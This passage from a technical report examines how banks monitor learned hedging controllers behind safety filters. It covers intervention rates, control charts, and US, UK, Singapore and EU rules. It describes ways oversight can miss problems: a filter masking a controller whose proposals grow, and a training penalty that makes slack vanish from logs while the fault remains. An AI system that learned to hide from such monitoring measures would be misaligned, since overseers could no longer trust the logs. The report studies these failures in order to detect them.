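| Looser limits | Rerun the March proposals through the January limits | The old limits would have changed more trades |
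| Faulty logging | Count the records, match them to the venue's orders, and submit a test proposal that the filter should cut | Records are missing, or the cut does not appear in the log |

The easiest check is to compare the hash of the controller's parameter file across records. If the hash has been the same in every record since January, the controller hasn't changed, and any improvement must come from the conditions it faces.

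Suppose the hash did change, and rerunning March's proposals through January's limits gives an intervention rate of 7 per cent. The looser limits then account for 3 of the 4 percentage points, which leaves at most a modest improvement to explain. This split is approximate because the replay uses the positions the desk actually held in March, and the desk might have held smaller ones under January's limits.

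The filter's intervention rate can fall for several reasons at once. If a firm loosens its limits in a calm market because the filter rarely seems needed, both the looser limits and the calm market will lower the rate. The firm won't learn how good the controller is until volatility returns.

### How a filter can hide a worsening controller

In case A, where the desk holds 460 contracts, the filter reduces any proposal above 20 contracts to 20. If the controller's proposals here grew from 30 to 500 over several months, the executed trade and the intervention rate would stay the same, but the distance between the proposed and executed trades would grow from 10 contracts to 480.

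*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this effect action aliasing. All these proposals earn the same reward, so training does not favor 30 over 500.

Reports on executed trades would not show the problem either, because the desk would stay within its limits and its hedging errors and trading costs would look normal. If the filter then failed and the order went through, a proposal of 500 would take the desk to 960 contracts, nearly twice its cap.

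Firms should therefore evaluate proposals and executed trades separately, because a single combined score would let a good filter make up for a bad controller. The useful measures for proposals are how many would have broken a real limit and by how much. For executed trades, they are actual breaches, hedging error and trading costs.

Testing the controller's proposals on recent inputs as well as a fixed library of stored ones helps. A controller with fixed parameters and no random draw always makes the same proposals for the same inputs, so the library can reveal only changes to the controller. Recent inputs can show that the market has moved away from the conditions in which the controller was trained.

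### What happens when the filter is removed

Experiments with robots show how much a controller can come to depend on its filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained controllers to fly a simulated drone in a figure of eight, some with a filter and some without. For the filtered versions, they started training flights only from safe positions and penalized the controller in proportion to the squared distance between proposed and executed actions. They trained each version five times and tested the resulting controllers from 100 starting points. The highest possible score was 250.

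| Training | Score with the filter | Score without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The first three filter-trained versions are almost indistinguishable with the filter on, so reports on filtered flights would not have shown that two of them can barely fly the course without it.

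Every version broke the limits once the filter was off, including those with heavy penalties, so a good score without the filter did not mean safe flight. The course extended slightly beyond the permitted space, so a drone could follow it more closely by leaving that space. This probably helps explain why the controller trained without a filter scored higher with the filter off.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, tested three simulated robots that had to cross an arena with four obstacles, running 100 test episodes for each of three training runs. Robots trained with a standard algorithm and a filter all reached their goals after the filter was removed, but there was a collision in 98.3 per cent of episodes. Measuring only task success would have missed these collisions.

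Gadipudi and colleagues blame action aliasing and a gap in the training data. Because the filter prevented collisions, the data included almost no near-collisions. They then trained the controller only on executed actions and had it copy the filter's outputs in artificial near-collisions. This version had no collisions in the same test. With 16 robots, far more than in training, it collided in 7 per cent of episodes, compared with 100 per cent for the standard algorithm.

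A trading firm could apply the idea by adding simulated states close to its limits to the training data. It is unknown whether this would work as well for a hedging controller, because markets are much harder to simulate than robots in an arena.

### When dependence on the filter matters

Training with a filter can still help. On the simulated drone, controllers trained without one broke a limit in 82.8 per cent of training steps, compared with about 0.2 per cent for those trained with one. In tests on a real drone, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues raised the score from 263.5 to 316.1, out of a possible 375, by training with the filter and a penalty weight of 1.

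*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training a controller with a safety filter need not reduce its long-run performance. The proof requires that the filter prevent every violation, restrict the controller as little as possible, and stay on in live use. Under these conditions, the controller can depend on the filter without performing worse in the long run.

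Those conditions are hard to meet on a trading desk. Zhang's sign gate can rule out doing nothing even when every position is safe, so it restricts more than it needs to. The limits also change. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a paper on training robots to avoid unnecessary overrides, says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. When the market risk team lowers a position cap from 600 to 500, the controller is running with a filter it may never have trained with. Reviewers should compare its proposals before and after every such change.

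Reviewers should expect a controller trained with a safety filter to do badly in a simulation with the filter off. A single score from this test is a poor guide to live trading, but a decline from one quarter to the next is more useful because it shows that the controller depends more on the filter than it did before.

An intervention rate that stops falling during training can also be a warning. Cao and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart. The fallback policy steered the cart towards the centre, but in some runs the task was to hold the cart 10 or 20 centimetres away from it. In those runs, interventions fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, as the errors in the algorithm's estimates of future reward rose sharply. More training wouldn't have resolved a conflict between the two goals. On a hedging desk, a persistently high rate may mean that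 the hedge needs more contracts than the limits allow, and somebody has to decide which to change.

### Penalising slack in the training reward

Zhang's penalty on slack during training discourages the controller from entering situations where the limits can't all hold, but it can also teach the controller to avoid the limits altogether.

Gadipudi and colleagues tested this danger with CBF-RL, an earlier method that penalises both interventions and movement towards a limit. They built it on the standard algorithm from their own test and changed only the reward. The share of episodes with a collision fell from 98.3 to 44 per cent, but the share of robots that reached their goals fell from 100 to 11.4 per cent. Every route in a crowded arena passes close to something, so the safest way to avoid the penalty was to move very little. A hedging controller could respond similarly by holding too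 few futures, which would leave the options book under-hedged despite an excellent slack record.

In Case C, the controller could have avoided the slack only by buying less in the previous second, before the cap fell. Training might therefore make it trade more slowly at all times, which could be prudent or could leave the desk exposed.

Penalizing slack also turns a monitoring measure into a training target. In case B, the faulty setting made the filter use slack for any proposal above 30 contracts. A controller trained under that setting with the penalty could learn to propose 30 or fewer. The slack would then disappear from the log even though the faulty setting remained, and it would return the next time an unusual market led the controller to propose 50.

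Some designs leave safety out of the reward. *FAITH* (2026), a method for complex robots, trains through the filter but rewards only the task. Relying on the reward without a filter looks worse. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a reward built around stability could not reproduce what the filter contributed.

A small penalty on the distance between proposed and executed trades seems reasonable for a desk that will always keep its filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that such a penalty raised the score in the simulated drone tests, although the effect depended on the penalty's weight. The penalty also discourages the extreme proposals that would otherwise go unpenalised because of action aliasing. Whatever the firm penalises, it should keep at least one safety measure out of training, such as the share of proposals that would break a limit in stress scenarios the developers never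 see.

### What a day without slack proves

Suppose a desk completes a day of 23,400 steps with no slack. If slack occurs with probability $p$ at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of a clean day is $(1-p)^{23400}$. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/23400} \approx \frac{3}{23400} \approx 0.013\%.$$

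At that rate the desk would expect three slack events a day. One day without any is therefore not enough to tell a desk that never uses slack from one that uses it a few times a day.

The real bound is weaker because market conditions persist from one second to the next. If the market was calm at 10:15:12, it was probably calm at 10:15:13 too, so the second observation adds little information. A rough correction is to divide the day into blocks with constant conditions and count each block once.

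| How long conditions last | Independent observations in a day | Upper bound after a clean day |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 23,400 | 0.013% of seconds |
| One minute | 390 | 0.77% of minutes |
| Half an hour | 13 | 21% of half-hours |
| The whole day | 1 | 95% of days |

The single calm day in the last row is almost no evidence about other days. Even 252 clean days would be consistent with slack on 1.2 per cent of days, or about three a year. Volatile days also cluster, so a calm year is weaker evidence than that figure implies. A firm that wants to know how its limits behave in a crisis will learn more from simulating sudden cuts in the cap than from waiting.

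### Detecting a change without too many false alarms

A control chart is the simplest way to tell whether a measure has really changed. The firm takes the measure's values from a period that reviewers have examined and found normal, then calculates their average and their standard deviation, which is how much they usually vary. An alarm goes off when a new value is more than three standard deviations from the average.

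For a desk whose daily intervention rate averaged 5 per cent, the standard deviation would be only 0.14 percentage points if all 23,400 steps in a day were independent. Interventions cluster, however, so the firm should measure the variation between days directly. If the measured standard deviation is 0.5 points, alarm limits set three standard deviations from the mean are 3.5 and 6.5 per cent.

If the daily rates are independent and normally distributed, a healthy desk will cross a three-standard-deviation limit on 0.27 per cent of days, or about once in 370 trading days. Eight independent charts would produce a false alarm about every 47 trading days. With limits at two standard deviations, a single chart would produce one about every 22 trading days, and staff learn to ignore alarms that are false this often.

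The chart is slow to detect small changes. If the average rose from 5 to 5.5 per cent, the desk would take about 44 trading days, on average, to cross the upper limit. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is faster because it adds up small excesses. Each day the firm calculates

$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\ S_{t-1} + \frac{x_t - 5}{0.5} - 0.5\right),$$

where $x_t$ is the day's intervention rate in per cent. The sum starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds 5. Subtracting 0.5 each day makes the sum fall back towards zero as long as the average stays at 5 per cent.

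| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate (%) | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |

No day comes near the 6.5 per cent limit, but the sum triggers an alarm on day 8. On average, this rule detects a rise of half a percentage point in about 10 trading days. A matching sum for falling rates is just as important, since a fall may mean that the limits have loosened or the log has lost records. With both sums running, a healthy desk would have a false alarm about once in 465 trading days.

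These figures assume that each day's rate is independent of the previous day's, which is rarely true in markets. A volatile fortnight can set off the alarm even if the controller and the limits haven't changed. One remedy is to chart the difference between the actual rate and the rate predicted from past data, given that day's volatility and room under the limits. The firm should then run the rule over a year or more of reviewed records and count the alarms, because that count is a better guide to the false-alarm rate than the formula.

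The baseline should stay fixed until someone approves a new one. If the software recalculates it every night from the last 30 days of logs and the controller gets slightly worse each week, the baseline will shift too, and the alarm may never go off.

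## How the logs serve model-risk management in banks

The people who approve a new baseline in a bank usually work in model-risk management. They keep a list of the bank's models, test each one before use and check afterwards that it still works. The decision records contain much of what they need to test a learned controller and its filter. They need other evidence to answer some of their hardest questions, such as whether the controller was trained for the right goal.

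### The 2026 US guidance

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance SR 11-7, which US banks used for the next 15 years. Zhang's paper cites SR 11-7, but on 17 April 2026, six months after the paper appeared, the two agencies and the FDIC, which insures deposits, replaced that guidance with SR 26-2.

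The agencies expect the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does unusual business, such as hedging an options book with a neural network. The guidance does not cover investment managers such as Two Sigma.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. In a footnote, however, the agencies keep the power to act on violations of law, and on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. So a bank that documents its filter poorly has not broken a rule by doing so. But if a low slack penalty like the one in case B let oversized trades through for months because nobody had tested it, examiners could call that an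 unsafe practice.

*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, warns banks against relying on the word "guidance". It notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That finding supports the warning less than it seems to, because the Act concerns whether an agency must submit a text to Congress, and the finding didn't make SR 11-7 binding on banks. But examiners can still ask banks difficult questions, and Reuters reported in June that they had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

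The new text is also much shorter. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, lists what the agencies dropped, including detailed passages on checking computer code, early-warning measures and the analysis of overrides. In SR 11-7, an override was a person's decision to ignore or change a model's output, and frequent overrides were a sign that the model might need revision. A filter's interventions are automatic overrides, so a bank that already counts them has good reason to continue, even if the agencies no longer describe the practice in detail.

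How much testing a model needs now depends on its materiality, which combines how much of the bank's business relies on it with its purpose. The agencies generally regard models that manage a bank's financial risks as riskier than others, so a learned hedger would rank high even if its book were modest.

### Whether the filter is itself a model

If the filter is a model, SR 26-2 applies to it as well as to the controller. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories and produces "quantitative estimates". They exclude simple arithmetic, and also deterministic rule-based processes and software with no such theory behind "their design or use".

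The argument for excluding the filter is that it is deterministic, applies rules written by people, and uses no statistical, economic or financial theory.

The first premise is true, up to numerical error, but it gives the argument little support, because the Black–Scholes formula for option prices also gives the same answer every time and banks treat it as a model. The second is true of the limits themselves, since people at the bank choose them. The argument therefore depends on the third premise.

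Much of the theory in the filter, such as convex optimisation and barrier functions, is mathematical and does not describe markets. Under SR 11-7 this could have been enough to make the filter a model, because the old definition included mathematical theories. Orrick notes that the agencies have removed the word "mathematical". Whether the filter is a model now depends on whether it also uses statistical, economic or financial theory.

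The agencies' sentence reads more naturally if the no-theory condition applies to both deterministic rule-based processes and software. Orrick's summary attaches the condition only to software and lists deterministic rule-based processes as excluded outright. On that reading, the third premise is unnecessary, and a filter would be exempt however much it estimated. But it would be odd to exempt a credit scorecard, for example, because it adds up points by fixed rules, when a statistician chose those points from data on past borrowers.

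The filter's predicted next state is an estimate under any interpretation. A bank could still object that the filter outputs a trade, which is a decision rather than an estimate, but this argument would also exempt the learned controller, which outputs a trade too.

The answer therefore depends on what each limit needs to know.

To enforce a fixed position cap of 500, the filter adds the trade to the position and compares the result with the cap. This is arithmetic, and the rule that one trade may use at most half the remaining room adds only a subtraction and a division. If the market risk team derived the cap from a statistical model of losses, that model needs validation, but the check itself is still not a model.

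Suppose the bank's liquidity limit caps the expected price impact of a trade at 2 basis points, or 0.02 per cent. A common rule of thumb estimates the impact as $Y\sigma\sqrt{u/V}$, where $u$ is the size of the trade, $\sigma$ the daily volatility, $V$ the daily volume and $Y$ a coefficient that analysts fit to past trades. With $Y=1$, volatility of 1 per cent and a volume of 100,000 contracts, the limit allows 40 contracts. If the true coefficient is 1.5, those 40 contracts move the price by 3 basis points, and the filter should have allowed only about 18. The filter would still record zero slack. Model validation exists to find this kind of error, even though one could argue that a single formula isn't "complex".

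The sign gate also uses only arithmetic to check whether a trade points the same way as a signal, but the signal itself involves more than arithmetic if it comes from a forecast or a pricing model. Under SR 26-2, when a bank extends a model beyond its original application, sound practice includes considering further analysis and reviewing the existing controls. The gate may well be such an extension, because a forecast that once informed the size of a trade can now force a trade. For example, a gate favouring purchases made a desk buy 5 contracts while it was already over its cap.

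Unlike a filter made only of fixed caps, Tail-Safe's filter as a whole is probably a model, because it depends on a local model of how the market and the desk's holdings will change and on a bound for that model's errors. A bank could reasonably enter the hedging system in its inventory as one item, with the controller, the filter and each estimated quantity listed underneath.

How carefully anyone tests the filter should not depend on the label. The fault in case B was a slack penalty, a setting that involves no statistics. The OCC (2026) similarly notes, in a later framework for its examiners, that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

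### Whether a learned hedger counts as "agentic AI"

SR 26-2 covers AI models other than generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It does not define "agentic", so it is unclear whether it covers a hedger trained by reinforcement learning, because researchers in that field call the program that chooses actions an agent.

The argument for exclusion is that the hedger acts by sending trades towards the market all day without a person approving each one, and that its developers trained it to pursue a goal over many steps. The OCC's example of a "simple rules-based agent" suggests that its staff call anything with authority to act an agent, however crude it is, which would include the hedger.

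The argument against applying the exclusion to learned hedgers is that the agencies justify it by novelty, and these systems are not very new. Deep hedging dates from 2019, and reinforcement learning is decades older. A hedger like Zhang's takes a fixed list of inputs and returns one number per instrument. It can't use new tools, write its own instructions or decide to trade something else. Validators can therefore test it with ordinary methods, such as running it on data it has not seen, comparing it with a simpler hedge and measuring the errors. Those methods work poorly on systems that can take a much wider range of actions, which seems a better reason for the exclusion than novelty.

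Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said on 1 May that the guidance applies narrowly, to traditional models and basic AI applications, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. A neural network trained to limit extreme losses is not obviously "basic", so it is unclear whether the guidance covers it.

On balance, the second argument is stronger for a hedger with fixed parameters and a fixed set of instruments. The other reading also has the strange result that a bank would apply model-risk management to the filter, which estimates market impact, but not to the controller the filter is meant to restrain. If the hedger used a language model to read the news, the exclusion would be much harder to avoid.

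The agencies still expect a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for anything outside SR 26-2. They also planned to ask banks about AI directly. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC promised a request for information "in the near future" on generative AI, agentic AI and AI-based models. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned on 9 July, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December.

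The OCC published its framework for examiners on 4 November. It concerns "super intelligence", the US government's new term for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC directs it mainly at generative and agentic systems and leaves other AI models under the April guidance, so under both documents it matters which kind of system a model is. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no expectations for banks.

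It does show what an examiner might ask a hedging desk. One part distinguishes a person who approves each action from a person who watches and can step in. A hedger that decides once a second can make 23,400 trades a day, too many for anyone to approve, so it needs a trader who watches, and the bank would have to show that the trader can intervene in practice. Another part suggests monitoring average performance as well as rare events that could cause serious harm.

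### Matching the logs to the validation tasks

Validation under SR 26-2 consists of conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. The agencies also describe a model inventory, documentation and effective challenge, which is critical review by people who can get a model changed. The logs help with all of these, but with some much more than others.

| Task | What the logs supply | What they leave open |
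|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Reruns with one input or setting changed | Whether the objective, the simulator and the limits suit the bank |
| Outcomes analysis | Predicted and actual states, proposals, executed trades, fills | Extreme losses and conditions the desk has not met |
| Ongoing monitoring | Interventions, slack by limit, solver failures | Why a measure changed |
| Inventory | Hashes of the controller and the filter version that ran | Models that write no log |
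| Documentation | Settings, approvals, incident reports | Why the designers made their choices |
| Effective challenge | Evidence that a reviewer can recompute, and whether a setting changed afterwards | Whether the reviewer has enough standing |

**Outcomes analysis** compares a model's output with what happened. The filter predicts the desk's next state at every step, and the next record holds the actual state, so the comparison takes almost no extra work. Zhang's guarantee assumes that the prediction error never exceeds a known bound. If the bank sets the bound to cover 99 per cent of past errors, about 234 of the 23,400 steps in a day would exceed it, and the guarantee would not cover those steps. A validator should check that the count stays near 234 and then check how close the desk was to its limits on each of those steps, since a large error far from every limit does no harm. The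 errors should come from the learned controller's own trades, because Kushwaha and Biron's drone tests showed that a margin fitted to one controller can work badly for another.

The logs are much weaker evidence on extreme losses, which Zhang's controller learns to reduce. If outcomes are measured as daily profit or loss, the worst 2.5 per cent of a 252-day year is about six days. That is too few for their average to be a reliable test, particularly if four of them fell in the same week. Collecting 100 such days would take nearly 16 years, and the bank would have replaced the controller many times by then. The validator therefore has to use simulated losses as well, which means also relying on the simulator.

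**Ongoing monitoring** uses the trends and control charts already described. SR 26-2 adds that a bank should have procedures for responding to a problem before and after it approves a model. For a filter, this means deciding in advance how large a rise in the intervention rate would send the controller back for retraining, because a threshold chosen after a rise tends to be set just above it.

The logs help least with **conceptual soundness**. A replay can show that the filter let a desk use half of its remaining room, as designed, but not that half was a sensible choice or that the bank should care more about the worst few per cent of outcomes than about the average. To assess those choices, the validator needs the design documents and a conversation with the developers. Where a model's theory is hard to assess, the agencies accept interpretability measures or a comparison with other models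 as a more practical test. A validator could run a textbook hedge on the stored inputs and study the steps where it differs most from the network's hedge, though the differences don't show which hedge is right.

**The inventory** can supply the list of approved versions for the hash check that could have caught the alleged changes at Two Sigma. The check can also reveal a model in the inventory whose hash never appears in the decision records, which means that either the bank has stopped using it or its logging has failed. The agencies say **documentation** helps banks track recommendations, responses and exceptions. An incident review produces all three, but they become part of the model's documentation only if somebody files them with the model as well as with the trading desk.

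Effective challenge requires expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed. Orrick notes that the agencies now put less weight on separate reporting lines for validators and more on the rigour of the review. Good records support a rigorous review because a validator can recompute case C from the stored inputs without relying on the developers' account. They can also show that a challenge was ineffective, for example if a validator objected to a slack penalty of 10 in March and the penalty was still 10 in June.

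The agencies expect banks to validate a model before first using it, but they allow exceptions, such as for an urgent business need, with extra controls in the meantime. A tight filter is an obvious choice for such a control, but only if someone has already validated the filter itself. For example, a bank could run a new hedger with a position cap of 100 instead of 500 until validators finish their work.

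### Testing the controller and the filter, apart and together

The filter is the easier of the two to test alone, because a validator can feed it any state and any proposal, including absurd ones. In the running example it is even possible to work out on paper where the limits conflict. Let $q$ be the position and $v$ the last trade. The barrier allows a purchase of at most $(500-q)/2$, and the rate cap requires at least $v-30$. No trade satisfies both when

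$$v-30 > \frac{500-q}{2}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q+2v > 560.$$

Case C has $q=520$ and $v=40$, which gives 600, and the conflict there followed a cut in the cap. The formula raises the question of whether the desk can get into a conflict while the cap stays at 500, which the incident reviewers had no reason to consider.

It can, if the controller proposes a large enough trade. Suppose the desk holds 100 contracts, made no trade at the last step, and has a slack penalty of 1,000. The controller proposes buying 150 contracts at every step.

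| Step | Position before | Barrier allows at most | Rate cap allows | Trade | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | +200 | −30 to +30 | +30 | 130 |
| 2 | 130 | +185 | 0 to +60 | +60 | 190 |
| 3 | 190 | +155 | +30 to +90 | +90 | 280 |
| 4 | 280 | +110 | +60 to +120 | +110 | 390 |
| 5 | 390 | +55 | +80 to +140 | +80 | 470 |
| 6 | 470 | +15 | +50 to +110 | +50 | 520 |
| 7 | 520 | −10 | +20 to +80 | +20 | 540 |
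| 8 | 540 | −20 | −10 to +50 | −10 | 530 |

The desk went 40 contracts over a cap even though nobody had changed the cap, the data was accurate, and the solver worked correctly. The rate cap let purchases build up over four steps and then kept them from shrinking fast enough.

The fix from the review of case C would not have prevented this breach, because it exempts only the sales that the barrier requires. At steps 5 and 6 the barrier still allowed purchases, but smaller ones than the rate cap required, so the desk would still have reached 520. A better fix is to let the barrier override the rate cap whenever the two conflict. The desk would then buy 55 instead of 80 at step 5, and it would never pass 500.

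A log from a desk whose controller proposes 50 contracts at a time would never contain this event, however many years it covered. In fact, if no proposal exceeds 60, the two limits can't conflict while the cap stays fixed. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the desk starts without a conflict and its last trade was at most 60. The rate cap can't force a purchase larger than the last one, so the next trade $u$ is also at most 60. Because $u$ satisfies the barrier, $q \le 500-2u$. After the trade the position is $q+u$ and the last trade is $u$, so the quantity to compare with 560 is

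$$(q+u)+2u = q+3u \le 500+u \le 560.$$

The same reasoning then applies to the next step, as long as the orders fill. This is a property of the controller and the filter together, and neither testing the filter alone nor studying past proposals would establish it. It suggests a simple way to divide the work, in which the bank clips every proposal at 60 before it reaches the filter, and the filter's validators need to consider only proposals up to that size.

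Case C shows that the proof fails as soon as somebody lowers the cap, even with a proposal of only 50. Validators therefore also need to run the pair in simulation with sudden cuts in the cap, stale positions and partly filled orders.

Testing the controller alone, as in the drone experiments, mainly shows what could happen if the filter failed. A bank should base approval for live use mainly on tests of the controller and filter together, because that is how they will trade.

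SR 26-2 asks banks to consider aggregate risk, which includes the risk from several models relying on the same assumptions or data. If developers trained the controller in a simulated market and also took the filter's impact estimate from that simulator, both will share its errors. For example, if the simulator overstates liquidity, the controller will propose trades that are too large and the filter will approve them. Testing the controller and filter together in the same simulator would not reveal the error, so validators should use a market model that someone else built.

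### The UK and Singapore

The UK has kept a broader approach. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) took effect in May 2024 for UK banks, building societies and large investment firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model still includes mathematical theories and does not require the output to be an estimate. The PRA also wants firms to consider applying parts of their model-risk framework to complex, deterministic rules that materially affect business decisions, even when those rules are not models. Whether a filter counts as a model therefore matters far less under SS1/23, and a filter that changes a bank's hedges all day should get serious testing either way.

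Singapore's rules are framed around AI instead of models. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its final guidelines on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, with effort in proportion to risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The parts on oversight and risk-management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability from 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert.

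| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Singapore: MAS guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, on a narrow definition | Models, and some complex rules | All AI |
| Main audience | Banks above $30 billion in assets | Firms with approved internal capital models | All financial institutions |
| Learned hedger | Probably covered, unless it counts as agentic | Covered | Covered |
| Safety filter | Covered if it relies on estimates | Covered, or treated in a similar way | Probably relevant as a control on the hedger |
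| In effect | April 2026 | May 2024 | October 2027 and October 2028 |

A learned hedger is AI on any ordinary definition, so a bank in Singapore need not decide whether it is agentic before applying the guidelines. It is less clear whether the guidelines cover the filter, since an optimiser with hand-written limits may not be AI, but the filter would still matter as one of the controls on the hedger. According to MLex's (2025) summary, the consultation draft covered firm-wide AI inventories, testing and human oversight, and a bank could use the same decision records for all three.

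Singapore also holds institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, as CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports. In the US, SR 26-2 applies its principles to vendors' models but allows for cases where a bank doesn't receive the code. The decision record for a purchased hedger would then lack the parameter file. The bank could still log every input and proposal and replay its own filter, but it would need the vendor's help to rerun the controller and should secure that help before signing the contract.

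MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance for agentic AI would be useful, according to Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

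## What trading rules require and who is accountable

Unlike model-risk guidance, which covers a bank's models, trading rules cover the orders a firm sends to the market. The main rules in the EU and the UK are binding. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. Most of its record-keeping duties begin once an order exists, which is after a safety filter has run.

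It is easier to decide whether RTS 6 covers the filter than whether SR 26-2 does. ESMA defines an algorithm as a set of computerised rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order, such as its price or quantity. In case A the controller proposes 50 contracts and the filter cuts this to 20. The filter therefore determines the quantity, which makes it a trading algorithm or part of one, whether or not it is a model. The system stays within the rules even if a trader approves each order, but a hedger that only suggests trades for a trader to enter by hand falls outside them.

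### What RTS 6 makes firms record and do

The table shows how the main duties apply to case C, in which the filter bought 10 more contracts because the position cap was cut during rapid buying.

| Article | Duty | In case C |
|---|---|---|
| 5(7) | Record when a material software change happened, its nature, who made it and who approved it | The cut in the cap, if a limit counts as software |
| 9 | Validate algorithms and controls every year and fix any deficiencies | A chance to find the conflict between the limits in advance |
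| 12 | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once, and know which algorithm and trader sent each | Could cancel the purchase of 10 only before it filled |
| 13 and 17 | Replay order data to look for manipulation, and match the firm's logs against outside records | Shows the order for 10 and its fill, but not the proposal of 50 |
| 15 | Block orders that break price, size or message limits or threaten the firm's risk limits | A position check should have refused the purchase |
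| 16 | Monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds | An alert by 10:15:16.4 |
| 21(5) | Record clients' orders, alerts and changes to the filtering process | Applies to a broker that gives the desk direct access to the venue |
| 28 | Record every order immediately and keep the record for five years | The order for 10, if the firm trades at high frequency |

Changes to a cap or slack penalty belong in the change record, even if a firm considers them settings rather than software. Cutting the slack penalty from 1,000 to 10 in case B altered the filter's behaviour more than most code changes would. ESMA's examples of changes that may call for retesting include new thresholds and alert triggers.

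Under the FCA's *Chapter II Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), the UK version of these articles, the risk management function writes the annual validation report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it. The firm must also test its systems at twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months. Doubling the traffic wouldn't reveal the conflict in case C, which depends on the position, the last trade and the cap. Tests with sudden cuts in the cap fit better under Article 5, which requires that an algorithm not behave in unintended ways and that it keep working in stressed markets.

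The kill function can cancel orders but can't reverse a fill. If someone had used it just after the purchase in case C, the desk's position would have stayed at 530, because the function would have stopped the five sales that brought it back to 500. Article 14 requires arrangements for managing positions after a shutdown, so a hedging desk needs a named trader who can take over the hedge.

Article 13 requires the surveillance system to play back orders and transactions so that staff can look for signs of manipulation. This kind of replay is narrower than recomputing a decision, and a firm could provide it without storing the filter's inputs. Reconciliation is closer to what an incident reviewer needs, and it must happen in real time when the venue or broker supplies its data in real time. It would catch a fill of 8 contracts that the firm had logged as 10.

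A five-second limit on alerts is long for a desk that trades every second. In case C the desk went over its cap at 10:15:11.4, so an alert at the last permitted moment would have arrived when the position had already fallen to 501. The delay would do more harm in case B, where the faulty penalty lets through another 40 contracts each second. After five more seconds the desk would hold 700 contracts, unless another control stopped it.

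The trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must both monitor it. ESMA would not count the head of a trading desk as independent of its traders, and it considers that an IT department lacks the powers to challenge them.

EU rules classify a firm as high-frequency partly by its message rate, with a threshold of two messages a second, on average, in one instrument. A desk that sends one order a second is below the threshold, but slicing and cancelling orders could push it above. High-frequency status affects the format of a firm's order records more than how long the firm must keep them, because the five-year period in RTS 6 comes from a general duty on investment firms to keep such records.

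### Proposals that never became orders

In case A, the law clearly requires a record of the order for 20 contracts. It is much less clear whether the law also requires a record of the proposal to buy 50.

No article of RTS 6 expressly covers the proposal. The order records under Article 28 begin when the firm submits an order, and surveillance under Article 13 covers submitted orders. Article 15(6) covers orders that a control has blocked only if the firm still wants to send them. Article 21(5) has the closest wording, a "filtering process", but it concerns the access provider's own filter and the orders that clients have already sent to it.

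A better candidate is Article 74 of the MiFID Organisational Regulation, a separate set of EU rules, which requires firms to record every "initial decision to deal". The UK revoked that regulation in October 2025 and changed its regulators' rulebooks on the same day, according to the law firm CMS (2025). If the controller decides to buy 50 and the filter only corrects that decision, the initial decision was to buy 50. But the controller can't send an order by itself, so it seems more natural to say the firm decides only when the filter has finished. This second reading is weaker if the controller and the filter run as separate programs with separate owners. No regulator appears to have settled which reading is correct.

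A firm that doesn't keep the controller's proposals will still struggle to meet its other duties. It has to validate the controller every year and show that the controller doesn't behave in unintended ways. The filter can turn increasingly large proposals into the same order for 20, so a validator who has only the order records would see no sign of a problem.

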